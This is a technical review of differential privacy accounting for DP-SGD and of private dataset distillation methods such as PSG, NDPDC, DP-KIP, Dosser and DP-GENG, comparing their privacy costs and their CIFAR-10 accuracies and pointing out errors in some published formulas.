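| Advanced composition, as published in 2016 | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant, as published in 2016 | 1.26 |
| Rényi accountant with a newer conversion | 1.04 |
| Central-limit approximation | 0.94 |
| Exact value, which numerical accountants approach | about 0.95 |

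Every row uses the same training run. The central-limit approximation is only slightly too low here because, with ample noise, the sum of 10,000 small privacy losses is close to normally distributed. With $\mu = 0.254$, the whole run leaks about as much as one noisy average whose noise is 3.9 times its sensitivity.

A tighter calculation allows more training with the same noise. A data holder with a limit of 1.26 would have had to stop after 10,000 steps in 2016, but exact accounting allows nearly 17,000.

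For 40,000 steps, the 2016 paper reports an ε of 2.55 with the moments accountant and 24.22 with strong composition. The formula above gives 2.57, close to the moments accountant figure, but the paper's graph shows a value nearer 5. Andrei raised the mismatch with the maintainers of Google's privacy software in *Reproducing Figure 2 from the DP-SGD paper (Abadi et al., 2016)*. Ilya Mironov, one of the paper's authors, replied that the text was accurate and attributed the graph to buggy code.

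### What noise and clipping do to learning

A data holder with a fixed ε has to choose between many noisy steps and fewer steps with less noise in each. At a sampling rate of 1% and an ε of 1, 10,000 steps need a noise multiplier of about 3.8, and 40,000 steps need about 7.5, roughly twice as much noise per step.

Leakage rises steeply once the noise level $\sigma$ falls below 1, because it depends on $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$, which is 0.06 at $\sigma = 4$, 1.7 at $\sigma = 1$ and 54 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Lowering $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 uses up the privacy budget about 30 times as fast.

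If the data holder doubles the batch size and keeps 10,000 steps, the sampling rate doubles, and the noise multiplier has to rise from 3.8 to 7.5 to keep the same privacy guarantee. The program then divides by twice as many records, so the noise in the average gradient stays about the same. The larger batch represents the dataset better but takes twice the computation.

If the total computation is fixed instead, a larger batch means fewer steps, with less noise in each averaged gradient. Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size for handwritten digits was roughly the square root of the number of records, about 245 for 60,000 images.

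The noise in any one step can be much larger than the gradient. In a network with a million weights, $\sigma = 4$ and a batch of 500, the noise on the average has a length of about $8C$, while the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than $C$. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the useful part of the gradient keeps a similar direction over many steps.

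The clipping norm $C$ doesn't affect ε, since the noise grows with it, but it affects learning. Raising $C$ adds noise, while lowering it too far distorts the average gradient. In the hand calculation, the full gradients add up to (6.6, −5.6) and the clipped ones to (1.8, 0.8), so clipping reverses the direction of the second weight's update. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting $C$ to the median length of the unclipped gradients, although measuring that on private records also leaks a little.

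In that example, clipping removed 80% of record 3's gradient and left the others unchanged. Real training has the same bias. A network makes its largest errors on unusual records, so their gradients tend to be the longest and clipping shortens them the most.

In the run of 10,000 steps, a record takes part about 100 times, so it can push the weights by at most about $100C$ in total, before multiplying by the learning rate and dividing by $L$. On the same scale, the noise typically adds up to $400C$ in any one direction. One record's total push is therefore at most about a quarter of the typical noise, which is very close to the $\mu$ of 0.254 above.

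Even if their gradients always pointed the same way, four patients with the same rare disease could together produce a gradient only as large as the noise. Fifty similar patients could produce one about twelve times as large as the noise. The limit that stops a network from memorising one person's scan also stops it from learning a disease that only one or two people in the dataset have.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

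Much recent work concerns how records are randomly chosen for each step. With independent sampling, or Poisson sampling, a record in the 10,000-step run takes part 100 times on average, but the count varies by about 10 either way. A record that takes part 130 times leaks more. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) studies a scheme that uses every record in exactly the same number of randomly chosen steps. The paper proves that, among schemes that treat records independently and have the same average number of uses, this one is best both when the noise is very small and when it is very large.

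In more than 60 realistic settings, the new scheme needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. The gain came at low noise levels, and the two schemes were about equal when the noise was high. Exact accounting would require considering every possible combination of steps, so Dong and Özgür estimate δ by simulating many training outputs and add a correction for the chance that the estimate is wrong. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) develops simulation-free accounting methods for such schemes.

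DP-SGD can also correlate the noise across steps, so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. Suppose step 1 adds noise $z_1$ and step 2 adds $z_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each has variance 1. The total noise in the weights is $z_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_1$, which has variance 1.25, compared with 2 if the two steps used independent noise. But an attacker who sees both steps can undo the cancellation, and then a record used in step 1 is visible twice, at full and at half strength. To hide that record as well as independent noise would, the noise variance has to rise by a quarter. This brings the total to about 1.56, which is still less than 2.

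If the record is used in both steps, the advantage disappears, so these methods work best when a record's uses are far apart. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) combines correlated noise with a fixed number of uses per record.

Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that Rényi accountants can give tighter privacy bounds than numerical accountants when every batch has the same size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. Researchers generally expect numerical accountants, which are often called lossless, to do better. But a lossless accountant must represent the worst case with one pair of distributions that covers every ε at once, whereas a Rényi accountant can use a less pessimistic pair because it has to cover only one order $\alpha$. In Bok's comparisons, the Rényi accountant's bounds were looser for short runs in some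 settings and tighter as the number of steps grew. Both kinds of accountant give valid upper limits, so a data holder can compute both and report the smaller one.

Computing a separate gradient for each record used to make private training slow or memory-intensive. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google software library that computes these gradients in small groups, whose size users can adjust to fit the available memory. On one consumer graphics card, private training ran at 41% to 50% of non-private speed for image networks and at almost full speed for some sequence networks. With Opacus, another widely used library, a medium-sized image network trained about ten times more slowly than without privacy. Google has used JAX-Privacy to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, from scratch.

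McKenna and colleagues consider silent errors the most dangerous problem in practice. A bug that leaves out some of the noise makes the network train better, so nothing looks wrong. The library's clipping function provides its own sensitivity to prevent one such error, a mismatch between the noise and the clipping norm.

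## Where the noise goes when distillation is made private

The simplest way to make a distilled set private would be to add noise to the pixels of the finished images. *Turning Black Box into White Box* suggests this as one possible defence but doesn't test it. The noise has to scale with the sensitivity, which is how far one record can move the finished images. Nobody has a useful limit on that, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, in which every pixel jumps from one end of its range to the other. For 100 CIFAR-10 images with pixels between −1 and 1, the worst-case sensitivity is about 1,100. At ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the noise has to be 3.73 times the sensitivity, or about 4,100 on every pixel.

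Private methods therefore add noise earlier, while each record's contribution is still separate and can be clipped. Some add it to the matching signal and then fit the images to the noisy version. Others add it to the gradient that updates the images. A data holder could also train the teacher network with DP-SGD and distil from it.

The last two options are DP-SGD in the strict sense because the noisy gradient directly updates what is being trained, either the images or the teacher's weights. Methods that protect the matching signal also clip and add noise, but they use the result only as a target. All results here use δ = $10^{-5}$.

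### Noisy gradients as a target

Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2022), in *Private Set Generation with Discriminative Information*, made gradient matching private. Their method, PSG, works as follows:

1. Start the distilled images from random noise, with the same number for each class.
2. Create a network with random weights.
3. Pick a random batch of 256 records from the whole dataset and compute the network's gradient for each one. Clip each gradient to length $C = 0.1$, add them up, add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and divide by 256.
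4. Compute the network's gradient on the distilled images. Adjust the images so that this gradient points, layer by layer, in a direction closer to that of the noisy one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten batches, then train the network for a while on the distilled images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several rounds, then start again with a new random network.

Only step 3 reads private records, and one record changes the sum in that step by at most $C$. The network trains only on distilled images, so its training is post-processing. A Rényi accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the noisy gradients. For ten images per class at ε = 10, the schedule has ten batches, ten rounds and 1,000 networks, or 100,000 noisy gradients. On a dataset of 60,000 records, each record has a 0.43% chance of entering any one batch. The central-limit formula gives a noise multiplier of about 0.9, and Rényi accounting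 would give a slightly higher value.

A small network trained on 20 distilled images per class classified 95.6% of handwritten digits correctly at ε = 10 and 80.9% at ε = 1. On FashionMNIST, the figures were 77.7% and 70.2%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 52.6% for the same method without noise.

Enlarging the distilled set to 50 images per class lowered accuracy at ε = 10 to 94.0% on digits and 71.3% on FashionMNIST. Chen and colleagues suspect that each image receives a weaker signal when the set is larger. Their schedule also reads the private data 500,000 times for 50 images per class, five times as often as for ten. By the central-limit formula, the extra reads raise the noise in each gradient by about 80%, which probably explains part of the drop.

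They also tried using the noisy gradients to train a generator network that produces the distilled images. The images looked more realistic, but accuracy on FashionMNIST with 20 images per class fell to 70.7%.

### Noisy images and noisy features

Zheng and Li (2024), in *Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*, propose two methods that match averages. The simpler one, LDPDC, uses no network. To make one distilled image, it randomly includes or leaves out each record of a class, forming a group with an expected size of 50. It adds up the group's images pixel by pixel, adds noise to the sum, and divides by 50. It repeats this with a new group each time until each class has 50 distilled images.

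LDPDC doesn't need clipping, because the pixel range already limits the length of a CIFAR-10 image vector to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. The noise in each pixel of the sum has a standard deviation equal to that limit. Dividing the sum by 50 reduces this to about 1.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the images look like static. Averaging the 50 images of a class reduces the noise to about 0.16, and a network can learn roughly what the average picture looks like. The method takes little enough computation to run on a phone. Since every distilled image needs a new draw from the records, a larger distilled set weakens the privacy guarantee.

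Their other method, NDPDC, is a private form of distribution matching:

1. Start 50 distilled images per class from random noise.
2. In each of 10,000 iterations, create a network with random weights.
3. For each class, draw a random group of records with an expected size of 50. Apply the same random alteration, such as a flip or a crop, to the real and distilled images.
4. Pass both through the network and clip every feature vector to length $G = 1$.
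5. Add up the real feature vectors and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$.
6. Adjust the distilled images so that their features, scaled up to a group of 50, come closer to the noisy sum.

One record changes the sum by at most $G$. Clipping the distilled images' features adds no privacy loss and only keeps them on the same scale as the real images' features. A Rényi accountant computes ε using the newer, tighter conversion. On CIFAR-10, this run has the same sampling rate and number of steps as the 10,000-step DP-SGD example but a quarter of the noise, so its ε is 6.72 instead of about 1.

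The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on 50 distilled images per class, with ε in brackets. The last column gives results for distribution matching without noise.

| Dataset | LDPDC | NDPDC | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 85.8% (1.10) | 97.4% (6.12) | 98.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 64.0% (1.06) | 82.7% (5.45) | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8% (1.14) | 52.7% (6.72) | 59.7% |
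| CelebA, by gender | 68.7% (0.61) | 80.7% (0.71) | 84.1% |

With more noise, NDPDC reached 42.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

The ε values differ because the sampling rate is 50 divided by the class size, and the smallest class determines ε for the whole dataset. MNIST and FashionMNIST both have 60,000 training images, but MNIST's smallest class, the fives, has only 5,421, while every FashionMNIST class has 6,000. CelebA has two classes with tens of thousands of faces each, so its ε is far lower.

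NDPDC can also make a larger distilled set without additional privacy loss, because it adds noise to the features of the real records, and the amount of noise doesn't depend on how many images are later matched to them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 45.9% with ten images per class to 54.2% with 100, but was only 54.3% with 200. Zheng and Li suggest that it levelled off because the images had already captured all the information in the noisy features.

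Zheng and Li also closed some less obvious routes through which private data could leak. NDPDC omits batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale each image's features using the other images in the batch. With it, one record could change the features of all the others, and the limit of $G$ would no longer hold. Researchers also often rescale pixels by the mean and spread of the training set, but those statistics come from the records, so Zheng and Li use a fixed value of 0.5.

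Zheng and Li did not apply DP-SGD to distribution matching because its loss compares two averages, while DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record. The gradient with respect to the distilled images can still be split into one term per record, because the loss is a squared distance and its gradient is linear in the average of the real features. However, with 50 distilled CIFAR-10 images per class, each term would have 153,600 numbers that all need noise, compared with only 2,048 in a feature vector.

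A method can also add noise only once. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* points out that the private generator DP-MERF adds noise to a single average of simple random features, so its privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But that average is a much less informative signal. Zheng and Li tested DP-MERF on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, where it reached 17.1% accuracy.

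### DP-SGD on the distilled images

Vinaroz and Park (2023), in *Differentially Private Kernel Inducing Points using features from ScatterNets*, treat the distilled images as the weights of a model and train them with DP-SGD. This works because the regression coefficients $a$ in KIP depend only on the distilled images and their labels. The loss is then a sum with one term per record:

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - k_i^{\top} a\big)^2,$$

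where $k_i$ lists the similarities between record $i$ and each distilled image. The program can therefore compute a separate gradient for every record. DP-KIP, their method, runs as follows:

1. Draw every pixel of the distilled images from a normal distribution. Assign labels at random and keep them fixed.
2. Work out the noise multiplier $\sigma$ from the chosen ε, δ, batch size and number of steps, with a Rényi accountant that allows for random sampling.
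3. Pick a random batch of records and compute the gradient of each record's term with respect to all the distilled pixels.
4. Clip each gradient to length $C$, add them up and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. Update the images with the noisy gradient, and repeat from step 3.

One record can change the sum in step 4 by at most $C$. Vinaroz and Park start from noise because real starting images would need their own protection, which would use more of the privacy budget. They also don't optimise the labels, as ordinary KIP can do, because this would use the private data again.

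NDPDC adds noise to a sum over many records, so the noise does less damage as the number of records grows. An alternative is to add noise to each record's features once, at the start, and then reuse the noisy features. But that noise would have to hide each record on its own, and having more records wouldn't make it any less damaging.

Computing the similarities requires a network that has not learned from the private data. Without privacy, the most accurate choice is an infinitely wide convolutional network, but it takes hundreds of graphics processors. Vinaroz and Park use a scattering network, which runs on one processor and needs no training because its filters are fixed wavelets.

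DP-KIP needs to protect fewer numbers than PSG only when the distilled set is very small. Vinaroz and Park argue that it has this advantage because a few distilled images have fewer pixels than a network has weights. The table shows how many numbers receive noise on CIFAR-10 each time a method reads the private data. The PSG figure is for the three-layer network that these papers use.

| Method | What gets the noise | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
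|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSG | Network gradient | 320,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| NDPDC | Features of one class | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| DP-KIP | Pixels of the distilled set | 30,720 | 307,200 | 1,536,000 |

DP-KIP still improved with larger distilled sets. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression on the distilled images reached 46.6%, 48.6% and 49.7% accuracy at ε = 1 with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, and 50.4%, 54.4% and 58.7% at ε = 10.

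When Vinaroz and Park froze a random 1% of the pixels, accuracy with 50 images per class rose from 49.7% to 56.4% at ε = 1, and was still 55.2% at ε = 0.1. Removing 1% of the noisy numbers can't explain a gain that large, so the original runs may have used poorer settings.

The paper also reports that an ordinary network trained on 100 distilled FashionMNIST images reached 88.0% accuracy at ε = 1. Kernel regression, which DP-KIP optimised the images for, reached 83.3%. In Zheng and Li's tests, distribution matching without privacy reached 86.9% with five times as many images. The network results need independent confirmation.

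Thakur and colleagues, who distill patient tables, also add noise to the gradient of the distilled set. Their clinical models have no usable gradients, so they estimate them by changing the synthetic values slightly and measuring the loss again. They then clip the gradient of each synthetic row to length $C$, whereas DP-SGD clips the contribution of each real record. With this clipping, one patient could in principle reverse the gradient of every row at once, changing each by up to $2C$, and a larger dataset doesn't lower that limit.

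The program also adjusts the noise for each row so that the noise doesn't drown out the signal. If the program measures the signal on the gradient before adding noise, its choice of noise level leaks some information about the patients. The stated ε of about 2 to 3 holds only if the accounting allows for both effects.

### Why the original bilevel method is harder to protect

Chen and colleagues rejected the original bilevel method for private distillation because its nested optimisation makes one record's effect hard to quantify. The effect passes backwards through every step of the inner training run, and each step can enlarge it, with no limit on its final size. DP-KIP avoids the problem by replacing the inner run with a formula.

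A modified version could cap each record's influence. The inner run uses only distilled images, and the private records enter only through the final loss, which is an average over records. The method could compute each record's gradient with respect to the network's final weights, clip these gradients and add noise to their sum. The backward pass through the inner run would then be post-processing, as would the update to the learning rate, which the method also learns. Each round would use as much of the privacy budget as one step of DP-SGD. But the backward pass would amplify the noise along with the signal, and a long inner run could make the result useless.

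### A teacher trained with DP-SGD

Trajectory matching reads the records while it trains the expert networks. If those experts train with DP-SGD, the rest can follow without further privacy cost:

1. Start each expert from random weights, or from a network trained only on public data.
2. Train it on the private records with DP-SGD and save its weights after every pass through the data.
3. Add up the privacy cost of all the experts.
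4. Start the distilled images from noise or from public images, and match the saved trajectories for as long as necessary.

DP-SGD protects the weights after every step, so saving the whole trajectory adds no privacy loss compared with saving only the last weights. Step 4 uses only these protected weights, so the same ε and δ apply to the distilled images by post-processing. They would also apply to soft labels from the experts.

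Starting the synthetic images from real records, as MTT and DATM normally do, would void the privacy guarantee. With ten randomly chosen records per class on CIFAR-10, each record has a 0.2% chance of being used. If anyone can recognise a record in the finished image, the process exposes each record with that probability, so δ must be at least 0.002, which is 200 times the usual $10^{-5}$. With 1,000 images per class, δ would be at least 0.2.

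The main source of noise is the number of experts. MTT stores 200 expert trajectories, according to *TGDD* (2025), a paper on a related distillation method. All 200 experts learn from the same records, so their privacy losses accumulate. For a total ε of 10, each expert could have an ε of only about 0.5.

The noise would also distort the trajectories. Suppose a network with 320,000 weights trains with a noise multiplier of 4, an expected batch of 500 and a sampling rate of 1%. For a single expert, 10,000 such steps give an ε of about 0.95. Over 200 steps, or two passes through the data, the noise moves the weights by about $64C$ times the learning rate. The clipped gradients can move them by at most $200C$ times the learning rate, and usually move them much less, because gradients from different records partly cancel. If 200 experts had to share that ε, the noise would grow about 14-fold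 and move the weights more than four times as far as the gradients could. Distillation might average out some of this noise across the experts, as NDPDC does across its iterations.

No one appears to have published this method. In their 2025 review of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues describe private distillation with DP-KIP and with noise added to gradients or features, but mention no private version of trajectory matching. *Turning Black Box into White Box* suggests training the owner's network with DP-SGD as a defence but does not test it. Shi and colleagues considered training many feature extractors with DP-SGD for DP-GENG, but concluded that this is often impractical because each network would get too little of the privacy budget.

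DP-GENG uses one privately trained teacher, which first learns from images made by a private generator and then trains on the real records with DP-SGD for 20 passes. To keep each distilled image recognisable as a member of its class, DP-GENG compares the teacher's output for that image with its average output for generated images of the same class. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.8% to 65.5% at ε = 10 with 50 images per class. Training the teacher used about two fifths of the privacy budget, measured by the squared $\mu$ values that Gaussian differential privacy adds up.

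In principle, the experts for trajectory matching could learn only from a private generator's images, as DP-GENG's feature extractors do. A data holder could then train 200 experts without using any more privacy budget, but their trajectories would contain only what the generator had captured about the records. Using fewer trajectories might also save privacy budget. *TGDD* gets competitive results with just one, although it has no privacy protection and uses the trajectory to match features.

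### Sampling one class at a time

PSG and DP-KIP draw each batch from the whole dataset. NDPDC draws a separate group for each class, and so do the methods of Zheng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had argued in 2022 that matching features class by class "contradicts label privacy" and breaks the uniform sampling that the privacy calculation requires.

Zheng and Li answer the objection about sampling with a rule called parallel composition. Each record belongs to one class and affects only that class's noisy sums. The ε for the whole dataset is therefore the largest ε of any class, not the sum over all ten. Within a class, each record enters the group independently with a fixed probability, so the usual accounting for random sampling applies.

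They point out that every distilled image made from the truck records has the label "truck", whichever trucks are in the dataset, so the label doesn't help an attacker who wants to know whether a particular truck was there. This argument is sound when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record.

An attacker may instead already know that someone is in a hospital's dataset and want to learn their diagnosis, which is the label. The two datasets to compare then differ only in that person's label. With class-by-class sampling, changing the label moves the record from one class to another, which changes the noisy sums of both. Under the Rényi accountant, the privacy loss doubles. For the CIFAR-10 run of NDPDC, the central-limit approximation gives an ε of about 6.0 for adding or removing a record and about 9.1 for changing its label.

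With PSG, changing a label replaces one clipped gradient with another. This can move the sum by up to $2C$, so the protection is again weaker than the stated ε. Both kinds of sampling therefore protect labels, and class-by-class sampling doesn't seem to protect them less.

Class-by-class sampling depends on the list of classes and their sizes being public. NDPDC sets its sampling rate by dividing the group size by the number of records in the class, and the proof keeps that rate fixed when someone adds a record. This does no harm for CIFAR-10, where the class size of 5,000 images is public, but a hospital may not want to reveal how many of its patients have a rare disease.

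DP-GENG has a separate problem in its accounting. Shi and colleagues rearrange the central-limit formula to find how much noise the feature matching needs, but the published version has the fraction upside down. The correct form is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln\big(1 + \mu^2/(q^2 T)\big)}},$$

where $q$ is the sampling rate and $T$ the number of iterations. The paper has $q^2T/\mu^2$ inside the logarithm, so longer runs appear to need less noise. With their CIFAR-10 settings, which use batches of 128 from classes of 5,000 for 2,000 iterations, the published formula gives a noise multiplier of 1.46, and the correct one gives 1.01. If their program uses the published formula, the error adds unnecessary noise in that case. With 20,000 iterations it would give 0.72 where 2.54 is necessary, and the stated ε would be false.

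Small classes cause the most trouble for class-by-class sampling. The data of Thakur and colleagues, for example, include a class of 98 myeloma patients. If a data holder ran NDPDC on this class with the default group size of 50, each patient would have about a 51% chance of being sampled in each iteration, and after 10,000 iterations their ε would be in the thousands. Sampling an average of one patient per iteration would lower the rate to about 1%, but the noise would then be far larger than that patient's features.

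PSG draws from the whole dataset, so a patient with myeloma has the same chance of selection as anyone else and gets the same ε. But if 98 of the 60,000 people in a dataset have myeloma, a batch of 256 would contain fewer than one of them on average, and the distilled set would contain very little information about their disease.

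## What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy private distillation loses on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$. They trained small convolutional networks on datasets distilled by several methods, including their own, Dosser. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and the dash marks a missing result.

| Method | IPC 10 | IPC 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, no privacy | 52.1 | 60.6 |
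| PSG | 33.6 | – |
| NDPDC | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Dosser | 50.6 | 52.3 |

The figures for PSG and NDPDC come from the Dosser paper, but other researchers reported nearly the same accuracy. Zheng and Li's own figure for NDPDC with 50 images per class is 42.4%. Shi and colleagues report 39.8% and 42.6% for NDPDC, and 33.7% for PSG with ten images per class.

Published accuracies for DP-KIP conflict. Zheng and colleagues report 16.8% and 9.5% on CIFAR-10, far below the kernel-regression results of Vinaroz and Park, and the lower figure is no better than guessing. On FashionMNIST with ten images per class, Zheng and colleagues report 17.7% and Vinaroz and Park report 88.0%. Training details are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points, so DP-KIP's place in the ranking is unclear.

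Zheng and colleagues stress that Dosser with ten images per class comes within 1.5 accuracy points of distillation without privacy. The comparison favors Dosser, which cuts each distilled image into pieces and enlarges them, so that one stored image supplies several training images. The non-private results seem not to use this trick. Without it, Dosser reaches 44.2% and 49.1%, 7.9 and 11.5 points below the non-private figures.

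The non-private method in the table also dates from 2021. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports 78.1% accuracy with 50 images per class and no privacy guarantee. Dosser's accuracy is about 26 points lower.

### How Dosser recovers accuracy

Dosser collects and stores 10,000 noisy signals per class at the start, then takes 200,000 optimisation steps, so it uses each signal about 20 times. The images were still improving after 10,000 steps, especially with 50 images per class.

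Even when noisy signals are reused, the images mostly have to fit what the signals have in common, because they have too few pixel values to fit the noise in every signal. Fifty CIFAR-10 images have 153,600 pixel values, while the stored signals for their class contain about five million numbers.

Dosser also reduces the number of values that need noise:

1. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, makes 1,000 auxiliary images from prompts such as "A photo of a frog".
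2. For each random network, the program computes the features of these images and finds the 500 directions, out of 2,048, in which they vary most. This technique is called principal component analysis (PCA).
3. The program expresses each record's clipped features in those 500 directions, averages them over a batch and adds noise.
4. It compares the result with the distilled images' features in the same 500 directions.

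With NDPDC's group size of 50 and the noise multiplier of 3.8 that this many steps require at ε = 1, the noise on an average feature vector has a length of about 3.4. Keeping only 500 directions reduces that length to about 1.7. The true average is never longer than 1, so the noise is still larger than the true average, but by much less.

Zheng and colleagues prove a theorem about when the projection helps, comparing the squared error in the estimated class average with and without it. The projection reduces error by discarding uninformative random variation between records and by leaving fewer numbers that need noise. The projected vectors may also be shorter and so need less noise. However, the projection adds error by losing any part of the true average that lies outside the chosen directions. The paper also counts lost variation among useful features as a cost, but that term has a plus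 sign in the derivation, which makes it a benefit. This is because variation between records only makes an estimate of their average less precise.

The theorem bases the saving from shorter vectors on the longest projected vector among the records in the dataset, but differential privacy has to cover any possible record, including one whose features lie entirely in the chosen directions. A program could safely get the saving by clipping the projected vectors to a smaller length fixed in advance.

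In these measurements, projection substantially reduced the error when the noise was large, but could increase it when the noise was small, because losing information hurt accuracy more than reducing the noise helped. At intermediate noise levels, keeping 300 to 800 directions worked best.

The next table shows how much each idea contributes to accuracy on CIFAR-10. The top row already includes splitting and enlarging images, which is probably why its accuracy is slightly higher than NDPDC's.

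| Version | IPC 10, ε = 1 | IPC 50, ε = 1 | IPC 10, ε = 10 | IPC 50, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither idea | 41.7 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Reused signals | 47.7 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| Projection | 46.5 | 47.8 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| Both | 50.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 61.0 |

Reuse helps in every setting. Projection helps most with few images and strong noise, but it doesn't improve on reuse alone with 50 images per class at ε = 10.

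Zheng and colleagues suggest that PCA helps by concentrating the signal in a few directions, but this doesn't explain the large gain they saw when they kept all 2,048. Keeping every direction only rotates the features, which changes neither the distances between vectors nor the distribution of the noise. The gain must have another cause, such as a difference in how the program centres or scales the features.

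### What Dosser owes to public images

PSG and NDPDC use no public data, while Dosser's CIFAR-10 results rely on a generator trained on billions of web images. Zheng and colleagues also tried three generators trained with differential privacy, with the training using part of the same total ε of 1. Accuracy was 47.5% to 48.2% with ten images per class and 51.0% to 51.5% with 50. Reusing signals without projection gave 47.7% and 51.0%, so nearly all of Dosser's gain without public images comes from reuse.

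The paper's main text allocates 20% of ε to the private generator and 80% to the distillation, but the recommended split in an appendix table is the reverse.

Zheng and colleagues also trained networks directly on 10 or 50 images per class from the private generators. On CIFAR-10, these networks did no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues did not report the same test for Stable Diffusion's images, which use none of the privacy budget. Without that comparison, a data holder can't tell how much a private distilled set adds to what the public generator supplies alone.

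### How DP-GENG uses generated images

DP-GENG, the method of Shi and colleagues, relies more heavily on generated data. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. A method called PE (private evolution) uses a pre-trained generator to make 50,000 images. The private records influence them only through noisy votes for the generated images they most resemble.
2. The program groups the generated images of each class by their features and picks representatives as starting points. Each distilled image holds several smaller ones.
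3. Twenty feature extractors train on the generated images for 30 passes.
4. The teacher network trains on the generated images and then, with DP-SGD, on the records.
5. Over 2,000 iterations, the program matches the distilled images to noisy average features of the records. It also pulls each image towards the teacher's average output for generated images of the same class.

Shi and colleagues added the teacher because noisy matching alone made the distilled images drift until a network classified them with less confidence.

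Generation, matching and teacher training each use part of the privacy budget. At ε = 10 the total $\mu$ is 2.00, with 0.27 for generation, 1.48 for matching and 1.30 for the teacher. The squares of these three values add up to the square of the total, so the three steps use about 2%, 55% and 43% of the budget. Generation uses the least because the generator has already learned from public images.

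Shi and colleagues set these shares by a rule. They add noise to the generation step until the images' distance from the real data is 1.2 times what it would be with the full budget. They then give the teacher enough budget to reach 90% of the accuracy it would have with all of it, and the rest goes to matching. This split gave 65.5% accuracy with 50 images per class, while three other splits gave 57.2% to 61.3%. Finding the right noise levels takes trial runs on the private records, and the stated ε doesn't appear to include them.

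| Method, CIFAR-10 | IPC 10, ε = 1 | IPC 50, ε = 1 | IPC 10, ε = 10 | IPC 50, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDPDC | 39.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 53.9 |
| DP-GENG | 53.5 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 65.5 |

Shi and colleagues did not test Dosser, but DP-GENG is ahead of it in the two papers' results by about three points at ε = 1 and by one to four and a half points at ε = 10. The comparison is reasonable because the two papers report nearly identical figures for NDPDC.

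At ε = 10 with 50 images per class, generated starting images alone gave 48.7% accuracy, noisy matching alone gave 53.2%, and the two together gave 60.8% before the teacher was added. Accuracy also depends heavily on the generator. With DP-MERF, which uses no public data, the full method reached 56.4%, only 2.5 points above NDPDC.

Shi and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, on networks trained with 50 distilled images per class. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, random guessing finds 0.10% of members. LiRA found 0.10% at ε = 1, 0.14% at ε = 10, and 0.82% with distribution matching without privacy. They say the results validate their privacy calculation, but the low rates at ε = 1 and ε = 10 would also be consistent with a much larger ε.

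The calculation uses the central-limit approximation, which can understate ε. At ε = 1, the inverted fraction in the published noise formula is a bigger concern. The printed formula gives a noise multiplier of at most 0.58 for the matching step, but the correct formula requires at least 4.3, even if matching used the whole budget. If the program followed the printed formula, the true ε would be above 30.

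The accuracies suggest that the experiments didn't use the formula as printed. That formula would add less noise to the matching at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, yet accuracy was almost ten points lower at ε = 1. A noisier teacher could also explain some of that drop, so the only way to be sure is to check the code, which Shi and colleagues have published.

### Work in 2026

No later method appears to have reported higher accuracy for a private distilled set on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Work in 2026 has instead applied private distillation in other settings. In *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), each client distils its own images, protects every distillation step as DP-SGD does and uploads the result to a server. The guarantee covers one round of communication, so a client's privacy loss grows if it uploads another result distilled from the same images.

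Thakur and colleagues apply private distillation to patient tables. Their row-by-row adjustment can cut the noise to a quarter of the standard level, which preserves accuracy by weakening privacy.

### Compared with a private classifier

A data holder who needs only one classifier can train it directly on the records with DP-SGD. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that De and colleagues did this in 2022, with a large network and no public data, and reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8. The 2026 paper's own method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1, but that figure isn't comparable because the method protects the images but not their labels.

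*Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) raised the best accuracy at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3%. The network first learns from images generated by a random process, so the method needs no public photographs.

Pretraining on real photographs helps much more. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 for a large network pretrained on ImageNet.

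Part of the gap between these accuracies and those of distilled sets comes from the networks. Researchers usually test distilled sets on a small three-layer network. When Carlini, Feldman and Nasr trained such a network directly with DP-SGD, it reached 61% at ε = 8. Dosser, reusing signals but without public images, reaches 61.1% at ε = 10. On the small network, releasing data instead of a model therefore loses little accuracy.

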